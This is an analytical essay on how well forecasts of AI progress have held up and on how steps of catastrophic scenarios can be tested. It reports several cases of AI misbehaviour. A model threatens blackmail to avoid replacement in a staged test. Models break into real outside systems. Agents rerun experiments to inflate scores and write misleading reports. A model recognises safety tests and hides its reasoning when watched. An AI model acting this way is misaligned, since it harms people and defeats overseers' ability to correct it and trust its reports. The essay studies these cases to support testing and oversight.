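Vitor's limit failed within the agreed time, but Alexander's guess of a few months was also wrong. In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won, counting three prompts as passed, and had to withdraw the claim when Surge's evaluators accepted only one. In 2025 he judged that the first model to pass three was Imagen 3, in December 2024, two and a half years after the bet. Prediction market users were also too hopeful, giving a 62% chance that a model would be judged to have passed three by the end of 2023.

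Marcus objects in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that success on some prompts does not show that AI has mastered composition in general. Alexander's follow-up partly supports him, since GPT-4o failed a longer prompt in which a fox with lipstick and a basketball reads a newspaper while the raven on its shoulder holds a key. But Vitor had accepted the five prompts as a fair test of his claim, and a bet can't settle anything if people may change the test after seeing the result.

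Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in dozens of subjects, in January 2025. They never claimed that it marked a limit on AI, although it is often cited as a limit that has fallen. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the makers thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score was still 48.4% on 12 February 2026. This forecast of rapid progress was therefore slightly early.

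Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* later put Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. In September OpenAI listed 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for its own GPT-6 Astra, both using tools. Experts score around 90% in their own fields, but some of the official answers are wrong, so nobody knows what a perfect model would score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the exam among its legacy evaluations and uses the HLE-Diamond version in its main index.

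AI improved faster on FrontierMath. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, Terence Tao expected its hardest problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of it, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4. The revision means the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but it can hardly explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points in 14 months.

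Passing a claimed limit can also make AI look more capable than it is. Yudkowsky points out that the first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it showed that a machine could play superb chess without much general intelligence. Similarly, systems could do well on Winograd schemas by exploiting weaknesses in the test, without having the common sense it was meant to measure.

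### Limits that have lasted

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Because he set no date, his claim could be disproved but never conclusively confirmed. It has still held up well. LeCun's car that drives itself everywhere, the dishwasher and the coffee mugs in Humanity's First Exam all involve seeing or handling physical things.

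The mug example also shows that a limit can shrink without disappearing. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions of the same kinds as the embarrassing AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. In May and June 2026 they gave each question to five models four times and kept only the questions that at least one model got wrong at least once. By November the five best models answered nearly all of the exam correctly on a single try. This overstates the improvement, because one weak model's mistake was enough for a question to qualify. Still, choosing questions that AI had got wrong did not keep the exam hard for long. Most of the remaining errors were in visual perception.

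This pattern gives some support to testing first. AI's limits in seeing and handling things have outlasted its limits in language, mathematics and drawing. They are a better basis for a forecast than the general feeling Vitor relied on, that machines lack understanding.

### Forecasts of test scores

Trends have also been wrong, and some early forecasts of progress were far too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model had scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high, but a Google model reached 50.3% in June 2022. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, they expected 57.1% and the best model got 67.5%. Their forecast was too high on a test of whether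 image classifiers can withstand deliberate distortion, where they expected 70.4% and the best result was 66.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants in its 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and biology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. These covered subjects from renewable energy to nuclear weapons. Overall, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

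Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, though both groups were too cautious. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but systems reached that standard in July 2025. But there were only a few such questions, and they all depended on how quickly language models improved. One surprise could make a forecaster wrong on all of them, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated questions.

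None of these people extended a trend line, so their errors don't show how well a trend would have done. METR's time horizon allows a direct check. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the long-run doubling time of 207 days gives about 13 hours for November 2026. The 2024 models' faster doubling time of 143 days gives about 31 hours. METR's estimate that month was up to 27 hours, so the slower trend was too low by a factor of two and the faster one was nearly right. Someone who had assumed that o3 was close to the limit would have been wrong by a factor of almost 15. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but only a very large distortion would reverse the result.

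More recently, one prominent forecast has erred in the other direction, by predicting progress that was too fast. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which companies automate AI research and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. In February 2026, two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Their review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, puts real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months. They were most surprised by slow progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, where they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025.

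The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, groups of related predictions came out at 58 to 66% of the forecast pace, while treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters consider the higher figures a worse guide. They graded themselves, but they had no obvious reason to prefer the less flattering number. The grading covers only 2025, before the faster growth that METR and OpenAI measured in 2026, so the figure could be different now.

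Even so, *AI 2027* was much closer than the MATH forecast, though the two measured progress in different units. Steinhardt's forecasters expected a gain of 5.8 points in a year, and the real gain was about seven and a half times that, at 43.4. Progress in 2025 was about two thirds as fast as *AI 2027* assumed.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Introducing AI 2027* says it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. That is impressive, but the assessment comes from Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, and it concerns one forecaster whom people noticed because he had done well.

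Predictions about AI can take years to judge. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted human-level AI by 2027. After two years, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. The "on track" rating is generous, because a prediction can be on track for years and then fail.

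### Forecasts of effects in the world

The best-known overoptimistic predictions about AI concern jobs and products, where better test scores are only part of what has to change. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals in the United States still couldn't find enough radiologists in 2025. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing.

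As a claim about test scores, his remark did fairly well. In January 2020, Google researchers reported a system that beat six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. But radiologists also choose which scan to take, discuss it with other doctors and are responsible for the result, so a hospital can't drop them just because a program does one of their tasks better under test conditions.

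Carmakers made the same mistake more often, and had products to sell.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016: cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen shut down their self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Musk, October 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in one city in 2025 |

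Driverless cars did prove possible in a limited form, roughly when the optimists had expected the general form. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix.

*AI 2027* made a milder error of this kind by overestimating how much AI boosted researchers' productivity in early 2025. The AI Futures Project attributes this to not yet knowing the results of a METR trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on average when allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Models' scores on programming tests were improving during the same period.

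Some effects come sooner than expected. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022, which hardly anyone had predicted. An effect that nobody foresaw leaves no dated claim to check, so the record contains more effects that came late than effects that came early.

### What a good record on scores supports

A correct forecast of a benchmark score is good evidence for a forecast of real-world effects only when little else has to happen between the score and the effect. In mathematics, almost nothing else has to happen, because a proof is already the result. In the same announcement as GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score, OpenAI reported that the model had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Someone who had correctly forecast the score would have had good reason to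 expect new theorems.

Evidence from hacking is nearly as direct. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and its predecessor scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models might have seen these flaws in training, so it built another version from flaws disclosed in the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 39.0% and its predecessor's to 5.5%. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, but the old benchmark clearly overstated how well either model could exploit new ones. It also understated the improvement between models, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded about seven times as often on the new flaws. During this test, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which is already a real-world effect.

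In radiology and driving, a forecaster can be right about an AI system's test score and still be wrong by ten years about when the profession will change, because that also depends on rare cases, insurers, regulators and customers. Similarly, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* says that high accuracy on its test would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently.

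Forecasts of extinction have no track record. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the risk by 2100, and even survival until then would barely show whose estimate was better. The median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, so their implied chances of survival were 99.62% and 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters' figure by a factor of only 1.03.

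The Institute hoped to learn whether accuracy on short-term questions correlates with higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. Even a strong correlation would not show which estimates are right, because good judgement about next year's benchmarks may not carry over to a question on which nobody has had feedback. The AI experts' smaller errors about AI's progress therefore do not show that they are right about extinction. A superforecaster who was surprised by that progress has a reason to raise the 0.38% estimate. How far to raise it depends on what a more capable system would do and whether people could stop it, which a mathematics score does not measure.

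## Can the steps of a catastrophic scenario be tested now?

Researchers can already test many of the steps in a catastrophic scenario, and both sides can use the results. Testing a step gives people who want to test first an ability small enough to measure, and it gives people who rely on trends better evidence about the disputed step than another mathematics score would. This works only if both sides agree, before they see the result, that the scenario depends on that step.

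### AI that improves AI

In Yudkowsky's escape story, the system improves itself until it can overpower everyone, and *AI 2027* depends on companies automating AI research. Such research involves choosing a problem, thinking of an approach, writing the code, running the experiments and deciding what the results mean. Three studies from 2026 tested different parts of this work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes Epoch AI's October test of invention. Two models had to find a new training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a method humans had recently discovered in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

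Each model had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training AI, and no internet access. In a summary of the study, Owen and Bye (2026) explain that a generous reading would give Sol 35%. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure drops to 15% when both methods run for the same amount of time. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. Owen and Bye count Fable 5's attempt as no improvement.

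Both models also wrote misleading reports. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky results, which can make a useless method look good. The best of ten identical runs scores, on average, about one and a half standard deviations above the true value. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well.

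Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on text about SDPO, so their attempts tested whether they could carry out the idea more than whether they could invent it. They still didn't match the human result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper, so carrying out a known idea is evidently hard for these models too. But the study covers only one discovery, and a model that doesn't find SDPO might find something else.

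The second study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), had a narrower focus. It gave models eight research problems and tested how well they chose experiments and learned from the results. The tested model only described each experiment. A second model, the same one every time, wrote the code and reported the results, so programming skill could not decide the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and their best attempt was the standard for comparison.

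Every attempt had up to 40 hours on one GPU. The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours ÷ model's GPU hours, to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied a lot between problems. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

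The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, measured by score alone, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends come from the same experiments, and they can differ this much because extra computing time usually brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose each doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to the score, and the expert finishes at 1.0. A model that finishes at 1.1 reached the expert's score in half the GPU time, so its multiplier is 2. A model that finishes at 1.2 has a multiplier of 4, although its result is only 9% better than the first model's. The multiplier is the right measure if a shortage of computing time holds back research, and the score is better if what matters is the quality of the final result.

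Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the submissions for original ideas by comparing them with the published literature. It found no submission with a component that was new to science. Sceptics can fairly cite this, but the experts' submissions contained no such component either, and forty GPU hours may be too little for anyone to invent much. The models were clearly weaker at ruling out chance results. The best human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

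All eight problems came with a reliable score for checking whether an idea had worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance. Real research seldom has such a score, and the third study was designed with that difficulty in mind.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the agents' work. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, additional money for GPU time, and full access to the web. On a scale from 1 to 6, one of the agents' papers got a 2 and the other a 1. Both reviewers were sure the papers deserved rejection.

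The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But they failed at judgement. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Another tried a few signals inside a model and, when they didn't work, concluded that no such signal could. Both ended with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers warned them about many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course.

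A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which gave them expertise but may have made them less neutral.

### One set of results, two conclusions

Kapoor and Narayanan both worked on the third study. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they expect quick progress wherever a program can check the answer. Agents have already beaten human baselines on such tasks, including one run by the company Prime Intellect, where the goal is to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't think this progress will lead to an explosion, because the slowest part of a project limits the speed of the whole.

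This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a computer will run after an upgrade to one part. If AI speeds up a share s of the work k times and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If it speeds up 80% of the work that much, the project goes 4.8 times as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan would rightly call that a small gain compared with a hundredfold one, but it would still fit almost five years of progress into one year, which is alarming if safety measures take as long as before.

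Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, using Kokotajlo's estimates for everything else. The estimated chance that improving research judgement alone produces runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI is improving as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, but they measured only the choice of experiments. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe suggest that progress in choosing problems may be slower.

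Jaffe and Sherburn also tried an economic model in which AI progress sustains itself only if each gain in AI ability adds enough to research. The economists who built the model had estimated an effect of 0.09 per point on Epoch AI's index, below the 0.154 required. Adding the TasteVal result raises the effect to the required level under most plausible settings, but only if AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still pays for human researchers, progress sustains itself in far fewer cases. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for progress to sustain itself, though he notes that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

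So the argument depends largely on how much human work will remain. Some evidence comes from OpenAI, which asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. The researchers clearly find the agents very useful, but the company still describes people as central to the work.

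Both sides can state in advance what would change their minds. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with stronger models, and Epoch AI plans to repeat its own test in the same way. If agents soon write papers that such reviewers accept, the sceptics will lose their best evidence. If agents keep getting faster at scored problems but still fail at open questions, the dates in forecasts that treat the two as one skill will look much too early.

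### Dangerous knowledge

In another step, people might use AI to make a biological weapon. OpenAI already takes this risk seriously enough to apply extra safeguards. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family as "High" for biological and chemical risk, although none reached that level for AI self-improvement.

Researchers can test for dangerous knowledge with methods ranging from a written exam to a laboratory trial with beginners. Each kind of test resolves an objection to the previous one but still faces another.

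| Test | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in biology | Whether the model adds anything to a web search |
| Expert questions that a search can't answer | Whether knowing the facts helps with practical work |
| Finding out why a laboratory procedure failed | Whether a beginner would know what to ask, or could act on the answer |
| Harmless laboratory exercises for beginners, with or without AI | Whether the help extends to harder work in worse conditions |
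| A complete but harmless project for beginners, with or without AI | How many successes should cause alarm, and whether the project is a fair substitute |

By 2024, models had passed the first two kinds of test but were failing the third. The UK's AI Safety Institute found that they answered its hard questions about as well as doctoral students who had an hour per question and could look up anything. FutureHouse, a research organisation, found that they were well below that level at diagnosing failed procedures. But only the people in its comparison could use tools, so it may have understated the models' ability.

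Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it. If a model fails an easy test, it probably can't guide a beginner through the real task. If it passes, the objection in the right-hand column still stands, and the company can reasonably say that a harder test is needed before it accepts costly restrictions. But harder tests take time to build, so there may be a period when models pass every existing test, sceptics still find the evidence too weak, and nobody has a better test ready.

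One solution is to start at the bottom of the table. Researchers would first agree on a trial that would persuade nearly everyone, then work towards it before any model is likely to pass. In the most demanding version, beginners would have several months, a safe laboratory and a large cash prize for success. Half would have an AI mentor and the rest only the internet. Specialists would supervise throughout and prevent participants from carrying out any hazardous step.

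The trial needs a comparison group without AI, because if many beginners succeed without it, the danger is real but restricting the model will do little about it. The trial also needs many participants. If none of 20 people with AI help succeed, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 people with no successes. A trial that large would be extremely expensive, and the company might have released a better model by the time it finished.

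The trend argument is most useful here to people who want tests. They don't have to believe a forecast of catastrophe to accept that the next model will probably score higher than this one. If the trial takes a year to prepare, they should begin while models are still failing the easier tests.

### Misaligned conduct

A model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do, is harder to test than capabilities such as research skill and dangerous knowledge, because it depends on the situation. Testers can stage the situation. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, in 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 fictional emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In 84% of test runs, the model threatened to expose the affair, even when the emails said its replacement was more capable and shared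 its values.

This shows that a model on the market could produce blackmail without anyone asking for it, so such behaviour is not confined to fiction. But the 84% figure comes from one story, which the researchers wrote to see whether the model would do this. It doesn't measure how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Researchers can use a staged test to show that a step is possible and to study what makes it more or less likely.

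Real incidents are closer to the danger than staged scenarios are, but nobody controls the conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems without authorisation. All four happened during cybersecurity tests made by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

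Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This suggests such incidents were rare, but an earlier search had missed one of the four, and the reviewer was from the same model family as the models under review. Most of the 481 million records also showed no sign of internet access, so they provide little evidence of what a model does when it has the chance to break into something.

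The main dispute is over what the incidents mean. Anthropic told Congress that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that statement. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes this episode. The misconfigured network explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't fully explain what they did there. A model that has been told it is in a simulation may break into a system without having misaligned goals, but it should stop when it finds evidence that the system is real.

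Interpreting an incident therefore depends on what the model had reason to believe. METR's June progress report (2026) sorts incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and by how deceptive it was. Researchers can then compare incidents without settling whether a model has aims of its own. They could also safely repeat an incident on imitation systems, varying how clearly the target appears to be real. If the model stops once the signs are clear, better engineering would have prevented the harm, but if it carries on, repairing the network would not remove its tendency to do so.

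Bad aims can result from poor engineering, because companies produce a model's tendencies through training. If training caused the conduct of OpenAI's agents in July, as the Breakthrough Journal essay argues, a company could in principle find the fault and correct it. That is a more hopeful view than the idea that any sufficiently capable AI will turn on people.

### When a good result misleads

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, gives four reasons why researchers may be unable to tell whether an AI system is safe. Engineers can crash a car, learn roughly what a real crash would do, and fix the design. Karnofsky argues that a good test result for an AI system could mislead in ways that a crash test does not. He discloses in the essay that his wife is Anthropic's president.

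His first reason is the Lance Armstrong problem, named after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators exposed his doping. If researchers train a model to stop deceiving people and then see fewer deceptions, they can't tell from that result whether the model has become more honest or better at hiding its deception.

The King Lear problem is that an AI system might behave well only while people can switch it off. Two of Lear's daughters flattered him while he was deciding who would inherit his kingdom, then turned on him once they had it. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators can catch a carmaker by testing its cars on the road, but nobody can safely give an AI system control of the world to see how it behaves.

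Karnofsky's third reason is that AI in 2022 was too weak to study. Almost no system seemed to deceive its supervisors, so safety researchers were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. This reason applies much less now. He expected this and hoped researchers would create systems with early versions of the behaviour, as the blackmail test did. His remaining reason, the first contact problem, is that nobody has dealt with anything far more capable than people, so methods that work on human-level AI might fail on more capable systems.

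The first two problems get worse if a system can recognise a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in half of all real cases but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. Testers will see it misbehave in 5% of tests. If they train it until that figure reaches zero, they may have taught it only to recognise the remaining tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kirgis and colleagues didn't try to hide their test, partly because they think hiding tests from capable models is becoming impractical.

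Recognising a test can also make an AI system behave worse, so a system that treats the real world as a simulation may be more dangerous. In Anthropic's four incidents, the consequences were real even though the instructions said that nothing was.

Researchers can also examine a model's written reasoning. Epoch AI could tell that the two models had inflated their scores deliberately, or at least knowingly, because their written reasoning showed that they recognised the effect of the reruns. METR (2026) got access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning for its evaluation of the model. This is progress on the Lance Armstrong problem, but it helps only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

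The first contact problem supports a broader objection that tests of present systems provide little evidence about far stronger ones. Anthropic concedes part of this in its report, noting that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The reply is that people will not go from today's models to a superintelligence in one step, so a test of one model is decent evidence about the next. This fits the middle stage that Barnett and colleagues expect. The reply weakens as the steps get larger. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, there may be little time to test one generation before the next arrives, so the case of AI research affects all the others.

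Bad test results from a weak AI system are better evidence about stronger systems than good results are. A weak system may behave well because it can't get away with behaving badly. But if developers can't stop it from cheating when they can read its reasoning and run the same test a thousand times, they have little reason to expect that they could stop a stronger one.

### Checking a company's claim of safety

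In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. It reasoned that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from any misalignment that remained.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version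 led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review, but it made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change while Anthropic checked the text. A company that allows such criticism deserves some credit, but Anthropic's power to block it is a good reason to want stronger rights for outside reviewers.

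METR's reassurance again depends on the models lacking an ability, so it holds only until they gain it. In research, that may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low in this area too, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

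## How much evidence is needed before acting?

METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. A government that accepts both judgements still has to decide whether to act or wait, and waiting has consequences too.

Bengio and colleagues wrote their review to help policymakers with this evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching measures that don't work and waiting risks leaving society exposed. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The review recommends no policy, but it describes how several companies handled the dilemma in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies added safeguards when they released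 the models, without waiting for proof that the models would help.

### The cost of each mistake

Someone who acts on incomplete evidence may treat a harmless thing as dangerous or a dangerous thing as harmless. Philosophers call the chance of such errors inductive risk, and many argue that the harm each error would do should determine how much evidence is enough.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, applied this idea to AI after the journal Nature published an editorial against talk of AI doomsday. They borrow two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse than a needless test. Criminal courts accept some mistaken acquittals in order to avoid mistaken convictions. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing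 a real danger, acting is the better choice when

probability of danger > F / (F + M)

A hospital that considers a missed heart attack 99 times as bad as a needless test should test any patient whose chance of having a heart attack is above 1%. A court that considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 90%. Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about what to do because they weigh the possible mistakes differently.

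Price and Connelly's main cautionary example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the supplier Thiokol argued for hours that the cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, but engineers at the agency put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) add in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that nine earlier successes had made the warnings easier to neglect. Those successes were weak evidence of safety, because even with a 1 in 100 risk per launch, nine in a row would succeed 91% of the time.

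For AI that could threaten the species, Price and Connelly suggest a much stricter standard, based on commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. They call this a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. The standard is hard to apply because they don't say whether it covers each new model, each year or the whole future of AI. They also say very little about the harm a false alarm could do, though they write at length about the harm of missing a danger. Emergency rooms can tolerate many false alarms because a heart test is cheap, but no hospital would operate on everyone with chest pain.

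Price and Connelly ask only that Nature's editors not dismiss the risk as fearmongering. Discussing a danger is a much smaller step than restricting an industry, so it requires far less evidence. Their argument is a good case for discussion, but a case for restrictions would also need an estimate of the losses the restrictions would cause.

### One decision, worked through

Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 1,000 if it is. A protective measure costs 5 and would halve that loss. Doing nothing carries an expected loss of 20, which is 2% of 1,000. Acting now reduces the total to 15, with 5 for the measure and 10 for the remaining expected loss. In the formula, the loss from a false alarm is 5 and the loss from a missed danger is 495, because the measure would have saved 500 but cost 5. Acting therefore makes sense whenever the chance of danger is above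 1%.

If there is also a test that is free, never wrong and always in time, the government can wait for the result before acting. In 98 cases out of 100, the test shows no danger and the government spends nothing. In the other two, the government adopts the measure, pays 5 and still loses 500. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.02 × 505, or 10.1. The test-first view is right in this case, because waiting costs 4.9 less than acting now by avoiding the price of the measure in the 98% of cases where it isn't needed.

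The advantage of waiting for the test depends on whether it comes in time. If the probability that it comes too late to help is q, the expected loss from waiting rises to 10.1 + 9.9q. When q is above about 49%, this exceeds 15, and acting without the test is better.

A test that misses a real danger does the same damage as one that comes too late. Waiting for a test that never raises a false alarm is better than acting now only if the share of dangers it catches, multiplied by its chance of being on time, is above about 0.51. A test that catches 70% of dangers and has a 70% chance of being on time falls just short, at 0.49.

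False alarms do less harm in this example. Suppose a timely test catches 80% of real dangers but raises the alarm in 10% of harmless cases. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is 14%. The alarm is probably false, but 14% is far above the 1% needed to justify the measure. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and the government can reasonably do nothing.

If a test is too weak, its result can't change the decision. When a test catches only 40% of dangers and gives no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 2% to 1.2%, which is still high enough that the government should adopt the measure. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a similar case with GPT-6 Astra. The model recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone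 was reading. The testers informed OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A result like that leaves the chance of danger roughly unchanged, so it can't by itself justify a release.

As a middle option between acting and waiting, the government could adopt the measure now and drop it if the test result is clean. Suppose the measure costs 2 until the result arrives and another 3 afterwards. The expected cost is then about 12, and a late test hardly matters because the protection is already in place. This is better than waiting if the chance of a late test is above about 20%.

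| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 |
| Adopt the measure now and keep it | 15 |
| Adopt it now and drop it if the test is clean | 12.1 |
| Wait for a perfect test that is always in time | 10.1 |
| Wait for a perfect test that is too late half the time | 15.05 |
| Wait for a timely test that catches 80% of dangers and has 10% false alarms | 12.6 |

The third row holds only if the government drops the measure. Bengio and colleagues worry that the measure will become entrenched and stay in place, in which case the cost goes back to 15.

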